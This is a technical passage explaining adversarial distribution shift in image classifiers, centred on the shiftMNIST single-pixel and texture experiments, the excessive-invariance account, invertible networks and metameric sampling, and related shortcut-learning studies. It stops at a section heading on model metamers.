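# Adversarial distribution shift: label-preserving changes to training images, task-irrelevant features and the excessive-invariance account

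## Classifiers, predictive features and two kinds of adversarial example

Adversarial distribution shift is a change from training data to test data that removes or scrambles a feature a classifier relies on, while the correct label can still be read from the rest of the input. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the term in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, for neural networks that classify images. In their simplest case, they added a single pixel to every training image of a handwritten digit, at a position that revealed the digit, and left the pixel out of the test images. A standard network that made no errors on the training images misread about 74% of the test digits.

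The network had come to depend on the pixel, but researchers disagree about why. Jacobsen and colleagues blame excessive invariance, meaning that the network's output stays the same when the digit changes. Others argue that neural networks tend to rely on strong or simple signals, or that the training data don't show which feature matters. Choosing between these explanations requires some terms, most of which come from standard classifier training.

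### How a classifier learns from labelled images

An image classifier is a function that takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns one class from a fixed list. A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, combines them using adjustable weights, applies a simple non-linear function and hands on the result. With layers f₁ to f_L, the whole network F applies f₁ first and f_L last, and its output F(x) for an image x holds one score per class. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

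p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

where z_k is the logit for class k and C is the number of classes. The classifier, D from here on, returns the class with the highest probability.

Training sets the weights using a collection of images with their correct labels and a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy, which the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) derives from the statistical principle of maximum likelihood. For a single image, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In base 2, the loss is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for a probability of one half, and 3.32 bits for a probability of one tenth. Software normally uses the natural logarithm, which only changes the unit. The training program computes how a small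 change in each weight would alter the average loss, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label. Any property of the images that raises that probability will therefore lower the loss, whether it involves strokes and loops or pixels at the edge of the picture.

A network could reach a low loss on the training images by memorising them, so researchers keep back a test set. They usually do this by splitting one collection at random, so both parts come from the same distribution. This condition is known as i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". A good score on such a test set shows only that the network handles new images of the same sort. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, warns that if the distribution may shift between training and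 testing, no conclusion about generalisation follows without further assumptions.

### MNIST

Most of the controlled experiments on this subject use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Burges, Cortes and LeCun assembled in the 1990s. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes its contents and history. The common version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels, with ten classes for the digits 0 to 9. The digits came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had taken its training digits from about two thousand Census Bureau employees and its test digits from five hundred high-school students. The two groups wrote differently, and systems trained on the employees' digits had under 1% error on digits of that kind but roughly 10% on the students'. MNIST, the best-known i.i.d. benchmark in the field, exists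 partly because its makers wanted to remove this distribution shift, which they did by mixing the two sources and making a new split into training and test sets.

MNIST suits controlled tests because it is easy. People recognise essentially all the digits, and a wide range of networks get below 0.5% error. The main network in the Jacobsen experiments, trained on unaltered MNIST, had a test error of 0.39%. So if the error rises sharply after someone changes a single pixel, illegible handwriting and doubtful labels cannot explain the rise. The digits also sit near the middle of the grid and the border is normally blank, so an experimenter can add a feature there without covering any strokes.

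This ease also limits what an MNIST result can prove. Researchers widely regard the dataset as too simple for current work, and a single informative pixel on a blank border is a much more obvious cue than anything in a photograph. Such an experiment can show that a failure is possible and help to isolate its cause, but it can't show how often the failure happens in natural images.

### A digit with a class-coding pixel

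The literature uses the term oracle, written o, for whatever determines an image's true label. In practice the oracle is human judgement, so o(x) is the label a person would give to the image x. For an MNIST image that a person would read as a 3, o(x) is 3. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) also includes a "garbage" class, which the oracle assigns to images that no one could read as any digit.

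If we light up one pixel on the left border, at a position reserved for 3s, a person still reads a 3. The added pixel is therefore a label-preserving perturbation, a change Δ for which o(x + Δ) = o(x). Redrawing the strokes to form an 8 would not be label-preserving, because it changes the oracle's answer.

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) in effect tested whether such a small edit preserves the label. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and recoloured one pixel in each training image, with the same position and colour throughout a class. A network trained on the untouched photographs classified 99.52% of the altered ones correctly, against 99.96% of the originals. The edit therefore leaves the picture's content intact, whatever its effect on a network that trains on the altered images.

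Suppose every 3 in the training set has its pixel in the same place, every 8 has one in another place, and so on for all ten digits. The pixel's position then predicts the label perfectly in the training data, but the oracle does not use it. This makes it a task-irrelevant feature. If a network uses it instead of the strokes, it becomes a shortcut.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) did much to popularise the word "shortcut", using it to group many failures that had been reported separately. (Jacobsen was a joint first author of this paper as well.) In its toy example, a network classifies pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but dropped to guessing when the arrangement changed. At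 least three rules would have fitted the training data: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules also succeed on an i.i.d. test set, so distinguishing them requires a test set from another distribution.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. One cue was a metal token visible in the scans, which nobody had put there to fool anyone.

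In the digit example, the distribution shift removes the pixel. The test images are plain MNIST digits with their strokes and labels unchanged. The shift is adversarial because it is chosen to remove the feature the classifier relies on.

Adversarial distribution shift is easy to confuse with the more familiar kind of attack, but the two alter data at different stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, separates the training stage of a model from its deployment. An evasion attack, the familiar kind, alters the input to a finished model, while a poisoning attack tampers with the training data. The class-coding pixel is closest to what the taxonomy calls clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker has no control over the labels. It is nearly the reverse of a backdoor attack, in which the attacker plants a pattern in some of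 the training images and later adds the same pattern to a test image to cause an error. With the class-coding pixel, the error comes when the pattern is missing, so the network misclassifies ordinary digits that it would almost always have classified correctly had it trained on ordinary digits.

### Too sensitive, or too invariant

A function is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same. A good classifier must be invariant to many changes, because a 3 is still a 3 when it moves two pixels to the left. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026), in its discussion of explainability, describes the ideal model as one that is invariant to irrelevant changes and responds predictably to relevant ones. A classifier can fall short of this ideal by responding to irrelevant changes or by failing to respond to relevant ones. Each failure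 has a corresponding type of adversarial example, which is an input that someone has constructed to produce an error.

For a sensitivity-based adversarial example, start from an image x and alter it to get x′, such that

D(x′) ≠ D(x) while o(x′) = o(x).

In perturbation-based adversarial examples, as Jacobsen and colleagues call them, the prediction changes but the true label does not. Their formal definition is slightly weaker and requires only that the prediction change and that the new prediction be wrong. Most research adds a size limit, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖·‖ might be the number of altered pixels or the largest change in any one pixel. Researchers assume that a small enough change can't alter the true label, so they use the limit in place of an oracle, such as a person who labels every image.

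An invariance-based adversarial example reverses the two conditions:

D(x′) = D(x) while o(x′) ≠ o(x).

A classifier is excessively invariant when its answer stays the same after a change to the image that would lead a person to give a different label. Jacobsen and colleagues also define stricter versions, in which the logits, or the activations at some inner layer, must stay the same too.

The class-coding pixel shows that both kinds of adversarial example can come from the same shortcut. A classifier that uses only this pixel predicts 3 for an image of a 3 with the pixel in the position for 3s. Moving the pixel to the position for 8s creates a sensitivity-based example, because the prediction changes to 8 although a person still sees a 3. If the pixel instead stays in the position for 3s and the strokes are redrawn as an 8, the result is an invariance-based example, because the prediction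 remains 3 although a person now sees an 8.

Removing the pixel also preserves the label, so the resulting errors fit the first pair of conditions and look like excessive sensitivity. Jacobsen and colleagues nonetheless attribute them to excessive invariance, because without the pixel the network has only the strokes to go on, and it does not respond to them properly. The definitions alone can't show whether they are right about the cause.

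In fact, without a size limit, one and the same image can count as either type. Say that x′ is a 3 which the classifier labels as an 8, and compare it with two reference images that the classifier gets right:

| Image | Oracle o | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ (reference) | 3 | 3 |
| x′ (misclassified) | 3 | 8 |
| x₂ (reference) | 8 | 8 |

From x₁ to x′, the label stays at 3 but the prediction changes, which shows excessive sensitivity. From x₂ to x′, the label changes but the prediction stays at 8, which shows excessive invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues treat the two types as complementary ways of reaching the same errors.

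Tramèr and colleagues point out that invariance-based examples are trivial to find if only the final answer has to match and the change may be of any size. Given an 8, any ordinary digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would qualify. They therefore require that the classifier gets x right, that x′ lies within ε of x, and that a person can still read x′ as some digit. In their opening illustration, altering 20 of the 784 pixels turns a 3 into what people read as a 5, but an excessively invariant model still classifies it as a 3. If ε is too small for any change within it to alter the true label, invariance-based examples can't occur within ε, and only the other kind of adversarial example can. Jacobsen and colleagues' stricter version avoids the problem differently, by requiring equal logits, since a chance misclassification will hardly ever reproduce all ten scores.

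Researchers still measure both failures, because reducing one can worsen the other. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) tests networks that solve problems on graphs, using an oracle to determine whether an edit to the graph changes the right answer. After ordinary training, one model wrongly changed an answer on 2.91% of the pairs in which the edit preserved the right answer. Training for invariance cut this to between 0.52% and 2.02%, depending on the method, but also made the model less responsive to edits that did change the right answer. With one method, the response rate for one type of such edit fell from 82.5% to 75.1%.

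### Counting label information in bits

One more tool is needed, because the invariance account rests on an argument about information. The mutual information between two variables is the number of bits that knowing one of them tells about the other. For a label Y and a feature X,

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where the entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left over once the feature is known. Ten equally likely digits carry H(Y) = log₂(10) = 3.32 bits. In the altered training set the pixel's position settles the label completely, so nothing is left over and the pixel carries all 3.32 bits. The strokes carry practically all 3.32 as well, given that people can read nearly every digit. Together the two still carry 3.32 bits and not 6.64, because there is no more uncertainty to remove. Once the pixel is known, the strokes add zero.

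Cross-entropy is connected to this sum because a classifier that outputs the true frequency of each label given X has an average cross-entropy equal to H(Y | X). *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language* (2021) sets this out for discrete variables. Any other classifier that uses X does worse, so subtracting the average loss from 3.32 bits gives a lower bound on the information that the classifier's input holds about the label. Jacobsen and colleagues describe training as raising a bound of this kind for the logits. A network that uses only the pixel can bring its training loss arbitrarily close to zero. The bound then approaches its maximum of 3.32 bits, so learning the strokes as well would add almost nothing. On the test images, the strokes still carry 3.32 bits about the label, while the pixel carries none.

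## The single-pixel experiments on MNIST

The experiment with the class-coding pixel is one of two that Jacobsen and colleagues ran on altered versions of MNIST, which they named binary shiftMNIST and textured shiftMNIST.

### Two altered versions of MNIST

In binary shiftMNIST, the pixel is on the left border of the training images and is missing from the test images. Despite its name, the dataset keeps all ten classes.

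In textured shiftMNIST, the added feature is a texture that fills the background. Each class has its own texture in training. In the test set, textures are assigned at random, so a 3 is as likely to appear on the texture used for 8s in training as on its own.

A higher error on textured shiftMNIST than on binary shiftMNIST doesn't show that networks rely more readily on large cues than on small ones. The textures cover far more of the image than the pixel does, but the two test sets also alter the cue in different ways. The binary test set removes the pixel, while the textured one shuffles the textures, so the background indicates the wrong digit nine times out of ten. A network that has learned a little about the strokes might therefore do tolerably on the binary version, where nothing conflicts with the strokes, and still fail on the textured version, where the background usually does.

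### The error rates

Jacobsen and colleagues compared a ResNet with an invertible network. A ResNet is a standard convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, and each of its blocks adds its output to its input. An invertible network is built so that the input image can be recomputed exactly from the outputs. The researchers trained both with ordinary cross-entropy, then trained the invertible network again with their own loss, independence cross-entropy, which also penalises label information outside the logits.

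All of these networks had a training error near zero on both versions. Their test errors were very different:

| Network | Loss | Training error | Test error, binary | Test error, textured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | cross-entropy | near 0 | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Invertible network | cross-entropy | near 0 | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network | independence cross-entropy | near 0 | 34.73% | 59.99% |

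Even the best result for binary shiftMNIST is almost ninety times the 0.39% error that the main network had after training on unaltered MNIST.

Plain MNIST is a less suitable baseline for the textured version, because digits are probably harder to pick out on a patterned background than on a blank one. A fairer comparison would be a network trained from the start on digits randomly paired with textures. The extra difficulty could account for some of the 87.83%, but probably not much, given how easily networks learn these digits.

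Jacobsen and colleagues also reported the difference between the ResNet's error and the error with their new loss. For binary shiftMNIST they gave 38.33 percentage points, but the errors in their table, 73.80% and 34.73%, differ by 39.07 points. The discrepancy is too small to affect any conclusion.

More importantly, this difference combines two changes, since the ResNet and the last row of the table differ in both architecture and loss. Switching from the ResNet to the invertible network, with the loss unchanged, lowered the binary error by 16.71 points. Switching the loss, with the invertible network unchanged, lowered it by another 22.36. Crediting the new loss with the full 39 points would therefore overstate its effect by about three quarters. On the textured version, the same two steps lowered the error by 14.12 and 13.72 points.

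### How much of the digit the networks still used

An error of 73.80% is high, but it is lower than the error of about 90% expected from a network that looked only at the pixel. Without the pixel, all test images would look the same to such a network, and it would give them all the same answer. The MNIST test set has between 892 and 1,135 images of each digit, so the network would get roughly 9 to 11% right, depending on the answer.

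The ResNet classified 26.20% of the 10,000 test digits correctly, while a network that used only the pixel would get about 10%. The test images did not contain the pixel, so the extra correct answers can only have come from the strokes. The ResNet had learned something about the digits' shapes, but far too little to classify them reliably.

On textured shiftMNIST, a network that relied only on texture would again have an error of 90%, because the random pairing gives a digit the background it had in training one time in ten. The ResNet's error was 87.83%, which means about 217 more correct answers than the texture-only network would get on a test set of 10,000. Luck alone would seldom account for more than about 60, so the ResNet probably made some use of the strokes here too, but hardly any.

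We can put all six results on one scale by setting guessing at 0% and perfect reading at 100%. If a is the accuracy, the rescaled score is

(a − 0.1) / 0.9.

On binary shiftMNIST the ResNet then scores 18%, the invertible network 37%, and the invertible network with the new loss 61%. On textured shiftMNIST the scores are 2%, 18% and 33%. These scores make it easier to see how far each network was from ignoring the digit completely. They don't mean that the ResNet properly read 18% of the binary shiftMNIST digits and guessed the rest, because it could equally have had weak evidence about many of them.

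None of this is visible in the training error, as a hypothetical network shows. Its logit for each class is the sum of 10 points if the pixel is in that class's position and a score between −1 and 1 based on the strokes. During training, the logit for the correct class is always at least 9 and the other nine are never above 1, so the network makes no errors and its cross-entropy is at most 0.0044 bits, however poor the stroke scores are. Without the pixel, the answer depends entirely on the stroke scores, and if they rank the right digit first for 26% of the images, accuracy is 26%. A second network of this kind, with stroke scores that always rank the right digit first, would have the same training error but make no errors on the test. Real networks need not combine evidence this simply, but the example shows how three networks with near-perfect training results can have test errors of 73.80%,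 57.09% and 34.73%.

### Changing how much the digits vary

Jacobsen and colleagues changed the network and the loss but kept the digits as they were. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), which mainly studies synthetic images, changes the digits in an appendix on binary shiftMNIST to test whether variety in the handwriting affects what a network learns. The pixel is identical in every training image of a class, whereas people write a 3 in many different ways.

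The experiments grouped the MNIST digits by how much they differ from the usual form of their class. All of the experiments used ResNet-20, a small 20-layer network. It was trained on segments of 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100% of the digits, each digit with a pixel that coded its class, and there were five runs.

Each trained network then faced three test sets, which contained the digit without the pixel, the pixel without the digit, or both. Jacobsen and colleagues' test corresponds to the digit on its own. The other two sets help to distinguish networks that this one test might confuse, as the accuracies we would expect from four idealised networks show:

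| What the network uses | Digit only | Pixel only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pixel | about 10% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Only the strokes | near 100% | about 10% | near 100% |
| Whichever of the two is present | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| The two in combination, neither being enough alone | low | low | near 100% |

Networks in the first and last rows both do badly when the pixel is removed, and only the pixel-only test distinguishes them. The difference matters because a network in the last row has learned something about the strokes but can't use it without the pixel, while a network in the first row may have learned nothing about the strokes.

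*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* finds that convolutional networks generally prefer features with a stronger signal and less noise, whether the feature is a shape, a texture or a colour. If the same holds for shiftMNIST, a network should rely more on the strokes when the training digits are nearly alike, and more on the pixel when they vary. The appendix presents its runs as support for this, but it plots the accuracies as curves and doesn't tabulate them, so the runs are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

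The design may also mix the effect of the variety of the training images with the effect of their number. If the segments come straight from the 60,000 training images, the 1% segment has about 600 images, or 60 per digit, while the 100% segment has all 60,000. A small and uniform training set gives the network less to learn from, but it also makes the strokes easier to learn. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to hold the number of images fixed and change only how much they deviate.

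The paper also appears to misreport a result from the original experiment. It says that accuracy on binary shiftMNIST fell to 13% once the pixel was removed, but Jacobsen and colleagues' table gives the ResNet an error of 73.80%, which is an accuracy of 26.20%. The 13% figure most likely comes from the table's results for the textured version, where the error was 87.83% and the accuracy 12.17%. Dropping the decimals from that error before subtracting it from 100 gives 13. The mistake makes one pixel look more destructive than it was, since 13% is close to guessing and 26% is clearly above it.

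### Other networks, repeated runs and weaker cues

The original table covers two architectures and gives one number for each combination of network, loss and dataset. The networks had no pretraining on other images, and the added feature identified the class in every training image. Later researchers have mostly built datasets similar to shiftMNIST instead of repeating the original experiments, and some of these datasets help show how far the original results might generalize.

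In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) compared three types of network on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. Instead of a single pixel, their cue was a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels, about 2% of an MNIST image, whose position depended on the class. All the networks were nearly perfect on test images with the patch and much worse on test images without it.

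The drop was smallest for convolutional networks and largest for vision transformers, which cut the image into squares and learn how the squares relate to one another. Multilayer perceptrons, which connect every pixel to every unit of the first layer and have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, came in between. Suhail and Sethi also trained a generator to reconstruct images of the sort each network had learned from. The images from the convolutional networks showed coherent shapes, while those from the vision transformers were heavily distorted and dominated by traces of the patch.

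This ordering makes it unlikely that Jacobsen and colleagues chose an unusually susceptible type of network, because their ResNet is convolutional and the patch affected convolutional networks least. The ranking may be less secure than the drop, because it could also depend on the training settings. Suhail and Sethi found that all three architectures relied more on the patch when they were trained for longer or with a high learning rate, meaning larger adjustments to the weights at each step.

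If longer training strengthens a network's reliance on the pixel, its final error rate depends partly on when training stopped. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) trained a very small convolutional network many times to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. A coloured pixel in the upper left corner predicted the class perfectly. Each run lasted up to ten passes through the data, and the runs differed only in the random seed, which determines things such as the starting weights. Monin measured accuracy with and without the pixel after every training step.

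In many runs, accuracy with the pixel and accuracy without it rose together for a long time before a large, lasting gap opened. So these networks learned to classify the digits fairly well without the pixel, then lost much of that ability as training continued. Monin counted a run as degraded once the gap stayed above 5 percentage points for most of the next 90 steps, and ended a run early if accuracy with the pixel stayed above 99% while accuracy without it was more than 45 points lower. With two classes, a gap that wide means that accuracy without the pixel is close to chance.

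In the main batch, 84 other runs never degraded. Two independent batches had 6 and 10 such runs, along with 28 and 88 that degraded late enough for Monin's purposes. These counts don't give the true proportion of failures, because Monin excluded runs that degraded early or failed to learn. Still, the same network, trained on the same images with the same perfect cue, sometimes came to depend on the pixel and sometimes did not within the time allowed. The original shiftMNIST table can't show this variation between runs because it gives only one error rate per network.

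Monin mainly wanted to find out whether the failure could be predicted without looking at pixel-free images. A simple statistical model used nine quantities from the preceding 100 training steps, including the loss, the size of the weight changes and the network's confidence, to predict whether lasting degradation would begin within the next 200 steps. On unseen runs, with equal numbers of yes and no cases, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for a model given only the length of training so far. The same model was right only 58% of the time on a small multilayer perceptron, though a version restricted to the network's confidence and uncertainty reached 65%. These results suggest that the training process shows some signs of the failure in advance, even though training accuracy may look perfect.

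Monin's cue was perfectly correlated with the label, as in shiftMNIST, and Monin names this as a limitation. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025), a study of how networks express uncertainty, used a design that relaxes this correlation. It sorted the digits 1 to 9 into three classes (1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) and marked images with a single pixel at the top left, coloured red, green or blue according to class. The experimenters could choose what share of the training images carried the mark.

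Leaving some images unmarked changes what the loss rewards, because the pixel alone is no longer enough to bring the cross-entropy close to zero. If only half the images have the pixel, and the three classes are equally common, then a network that uses the pixel where it can and otherwise gives each class a probability of one third has an average loss of

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × log₂(3) = 0.79 bits.

The network can reduce this loss only by learning to read the unmarked digits, which it also needs to do on the test set. In the ten-class version, if just one image in ten were unmarked, a network that used only the pixel could not get its loss below 0.33 bits. Learning to read digits therefore fails to lower the loss only when all, or nearly all, of the training images are marked.

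A cue can also be imperfect because it is sometimes present but wrong. The pneumonia network that recognised hospitals had such a cue. Relying on the hospital alone would have caused many mistakes in training, so the network could still have reduced its loss by learning more about the lungs. Natural cues are usually wrong some of the time, so the error rates on shiftMNIST are a poor guide to how badly a network would do when a natural cue disappears.

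The experiments also don't show how pretraining would affect the result, because their networks start from random weights. Many practical image classifiers start from a network already trained on a large collection of photographs, which would be able to detect some edges and curves before it saw any MNIST digits. That might make the strokes easier to use from the first training step, or the network might still learn to rely on the pixel because the pixel is sufficient.

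## First view: the network has become too invariant

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the errors on shiftMNIST on excessive invariance. They argue that ordinary training makes networks too invariant in general, and that the missing pixel only exposes this weakness. Their evidence comes from a geometric toy problem and from images they constructed to have the same logits. They trace the weakness to the cross-entropy loss.

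### Pre-images

The pre-image of an image x is the set of all inputs that give the same output as x. A network has many layers, so the set depends on where we compare the outputs. Writing F_i for the first i layers, the pre-images of x are

- at layer i: all x* with F_i(x*) = F_i(x)
- at the logits: all x* with F(x*) = F(x)
- at the decision: all x* with D(x*) = D(x).

Each layer works only with the numbers from the layer before. If two images give the same activations at layer i, they must also give the same logits, and equal logits lead to the same decision. Each set therefore lies inside the next:

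layer pre-image ⊆ logit pre-image ⊆ decision pre-image.

Jacobsen and colleagues print the last inclusion in reverse. This must be a slip, because the printed version would mean that any two images with the same predicted class have identical logits.

Large pre-images are unavoidable. An MNIST classifier computes ten logits from 784 pixels, and if the computation were linear, the image could still change in at least 774 independent directions with all ten logits fixed. Large pre-images are also desirable, since a good classifier should give the same answer for thick and thin 3s. Invariance becomes excessive when the pre-image of a 3's logits also contains an image that people read as an 8.

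Metamers are two images that look different but give the same activations at a chosen layer. The word comes from research on colour vision, where physically different lights can look identical to a person.

### Two spheres in 100 dimensions

The toy problem involves two spheres with the same centre, in a space of 100 dimensions. The inner sphere has radius 1 and the outer one radius 10. A classifier receives a point's 100 coordinates and has to decide which sphere the point lies on. The radius r settles the answer:

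r² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₀².

The classifier in the example leaves out the last coordinate and adds up the squares of the first 99. Suppose it returns "outer" when the square root of this sum is above 5.5, halfway between the two radii.

The omission almost never causes an error on randomly chosen points. For a point on the inner sphere, the 99 squares can't add up to more than 1, so the classifier is always right. On the outer sphere, all 100 squares add up to 100, so each is 1 on average, and leaving one out typically gives a radius of about 9.95. The classifier makes a mistake only if the omitted square accounts for at least 69.75 of the 100. The probability of this is about 2 in 10²⁷ for a random point on the outer sphere, so a test set of random points would not reveal the problem.

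An attacker can still find a mistake easily, by changing only the coordinate that the classifier leaves out:

| Point | Last coordinate | Radius from the other 99 | True radius | True class | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inner point | 0.10 | 0.995 | 1 | inner | inner |
| Ordinary outer point | 1.00 | 9.95 | 10 | outer | outer |
| Inner point after the change | 9.95 | 0.995 | 10 | outer | inner |

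The last row starts from the point in the first row and raises its last coordinate from 0.10 to 9.95. This moves the point to the outer sphere, but the classifier's sum and answer don't change. The move of 9.85 is larger than the gap of 9 between the spheres, so a search limited to small changes would never find this point.

The example clearly separates accuracy from invariance, but it can't show that trained networks behave this way, because Jacobsen and colleagues wrote the classifier by hand. To show that, they needed a way to explore the pre-images of a trained network.

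### Building images that share their logits

In most networks, finding a pre-image is hard, because the layers discard information and there is no formula for going backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided the problem by building a classifier out of reversible steps. One such step, an additive coupling layer, splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ + t(x₁)

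where t can be any function, including a small neural network. To undo the step, we read x₁ off from y₁, compute t(x₁) again and subtract it from y₂. If x₁ = 3, x₂ = 5 and t(3) = 4, the output is (3, 9), and 9 − 4 gives back the 5. The function t never has to run backwards. An affine coupling layer also multiplies x₂ by a factor that depends on x₁, which the inverse then divides out.

Earlier reversible classifiers still ended with an ordinary layer that reduced the features to class scores and discarded other information. The fully invertible network has no such layer. It outputs as many numbers as it receives and uses some of them directly as logits. For a 784-pixel image of a digit, ten outputs are the logits, called the semantic variables z_s, and the other 774 are the nuisance variables z_n. The cross-entropy loss uses only z_s. Ideally, z_s would hold whatever distinguishes the digits,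 and z_n would hold things like slant and stroke thickness.

Metameric sampling tests whether it does:

1. Run an image a through the network and keep its logits, z_s(a).
2. Run an image b from another class through the network and keep its nuisance variables, z_n(b).
3. Put the two together and run the network backwards, which gives a new image x* = F⁻¹(z_s(a), z_n(b)).

Running x* forwards returns the same numbers, so x* has the same logits as a and therefore the same class probabilities. The appearance of x* depends on where the network encodes the class-specific content. If all of it is in z_s, x* should show the digit from a, perhaps with the slant of b. If much of it is in z_n, x* should show the digit from b.

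On MNIST, the new images looked like b. The same happened on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where images of very different objects shared all 1,000 logits. Jacobsen and colleagues concluded that one can alter the class-specific content of almost any image in this way without changing the output. They demonstrated this with example pictures and did not measure how often people recognised the object.

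The fully invertible network had a top-1 error of 29.50% on ImageNet, the share of test photographs for which its highest-scoring class was wrong. Standard convolutional networks of the time had similar error rates, so poor training alone doesn't explain the network's invariance. *Adversarial Examples* (2019), a set of reading notes on the subject, gives the architecture as the main drawback of the analysis, since people rarely use fully invertible networks in practice.

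Jacobsen and colleagues partly answered this objection by testing an ordinary ResNet with 152 layers. This network has no inverse, so they searched for metamers by adjusting the pixels of one photograph over 3,000 steps to bring its 1,000 logits close to those of a photograph from another class. Again, the resulting image did not look like the object whose logits it matched. The match is only approximate, but the test shows that such images don't require reversible layers.

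### Why cross-entropy permits it

The theoretical part of the account uses the chain rule for mutual information. Because the fully invertible network loses nothing, its outputs z_s and z_n together carry exactly as much information about the label y as the image x does. This total splits into two terms:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The total information about the label is the sum of two terms. The first is the label information in the logits, and the second is the label information that the nuisance variables add once the logits are known. Training with cross-entropy raises a lower bound on the first term. For ten equally likely digits the total is 3.32 bits, so if the logits carry all of it, the second term must be zero.

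It would be easy to conclude that the nuisance variables then contain nothing about the digit, but the second term counts only additional information. By themselves, the nuisance variables may carry anything from 0 to 3.32 bits, as long as they repeat what the logits already contain. In binary shiftMNIST the pixel and the strokes each determine the digit, so the network can put them in different places. Two idealised networks show the difference:

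| | Pixel in z_s, strokes in z_n | Pixel and strokes in z_s |
|---|---|---|
| I(y; z_s) in training | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| I(y; z_n given z_s) in training | 0 | 0 |
| I(y; z_n) in training | 3.32 bits | 0 |
| Lowest possible training loss | 0 | 0 |
| I(y; z_s) without the pixel | 0 | 3.32 bits |

Both networks can reach the minimum loss, but only the second network's logits contain useful information once the pixel is removed. The loss does not favor the second network. Jacobsen and colleagues regard this as a defect of cross-entropy, which independence cross-entropy is meant to correct.

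The training signal also shrinks. When cross-entropy uses the natural logarithm, its slope with respect to the correct logit is p − 1, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. An untrained network with p = 0.1 gets a slope of −0.9. If the pixel alone has already raised p to 0.999, the slope is −0.001, so the signal to strengthen the network's response to the strokes is 900 times weaker. It never quite reaches zero, but it becomes too weak to matter much in a normal training run.

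The argument explains why a network can stop after learning one sufficient feature, but not why that feature should be the pixel. A network that happened to learn the strokes first could also stop there, without learning the pixel, and it would pass the test. We can't predict which feature a network will use from the loss alone. We also need to know something about the network or the two features.

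The argument also depends on the training data. Unaltered MNIST has no added pixel, so the logits of an accurate network have to get their information from the strokes, though they could use only part of it. If a 7 differs from a 1 in several places, a classifier could rely on one difference and leave the others in z_n. This would explain metamers on ordinary MNIST, but the redundancy is harder to measure there than in a dataset with a deliberately added second cue.

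### Can we trust the inverse?

A network that is mathematically invertible may not be invertible on a computer, which stores numbers with limited precision. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) showed how this happens in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*. The paper tests a tool that Behrmann and Jacobsen, who was also a co-author, had used in their own work on excessive invariance.

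Their simplest example repeats an affine step that multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After ten steps, starting values of 1 and 2 both end up close to 0.137 and differ by only 10⁻¹⁰. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so it stores the same number in both cases, and no inverse can recover the original input. Inverting each step also multiplies any rounding error by ten, so an error of 10⁻⁸ grows to 100 over ten steps.

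Behrmann and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. An affine network reached a test accuracy of 89.07% but had an infinite reconstruction error, while an additive network with an accuracy of 89.73% remained invertible, with a reconstruction error of 0.043. A user could not have detected this difference from the accuracy. The training objective of generative models of this kind gives them some protection, but supervised training does not by default. Adding a small penalty kept the affine classifier stable, with an accuracy of 89.47%.

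Metameric sampling could be especially vulnerable because it inverts combinations of z_s and z_n that the network never produced in training. In a related test, Behrmann and colleagues tried to reconstruct images from other datasets with a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. Reconstruction worked for photographs of house numbers but failed completely for 37.0% of the images in a texture dataset and for every image of random noise.

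This is a reason to check each metamer, but hardly to dismiss them all. One can check a metamer by running the new image forwards and comparing its logits with those of image a. If they agree, the image is a metamer, even if the inverse is unstable. The search on the ordinary ResNet doesn't use an inverse, and neither do the later experiments with human observers.

### What people recognise in model metamers

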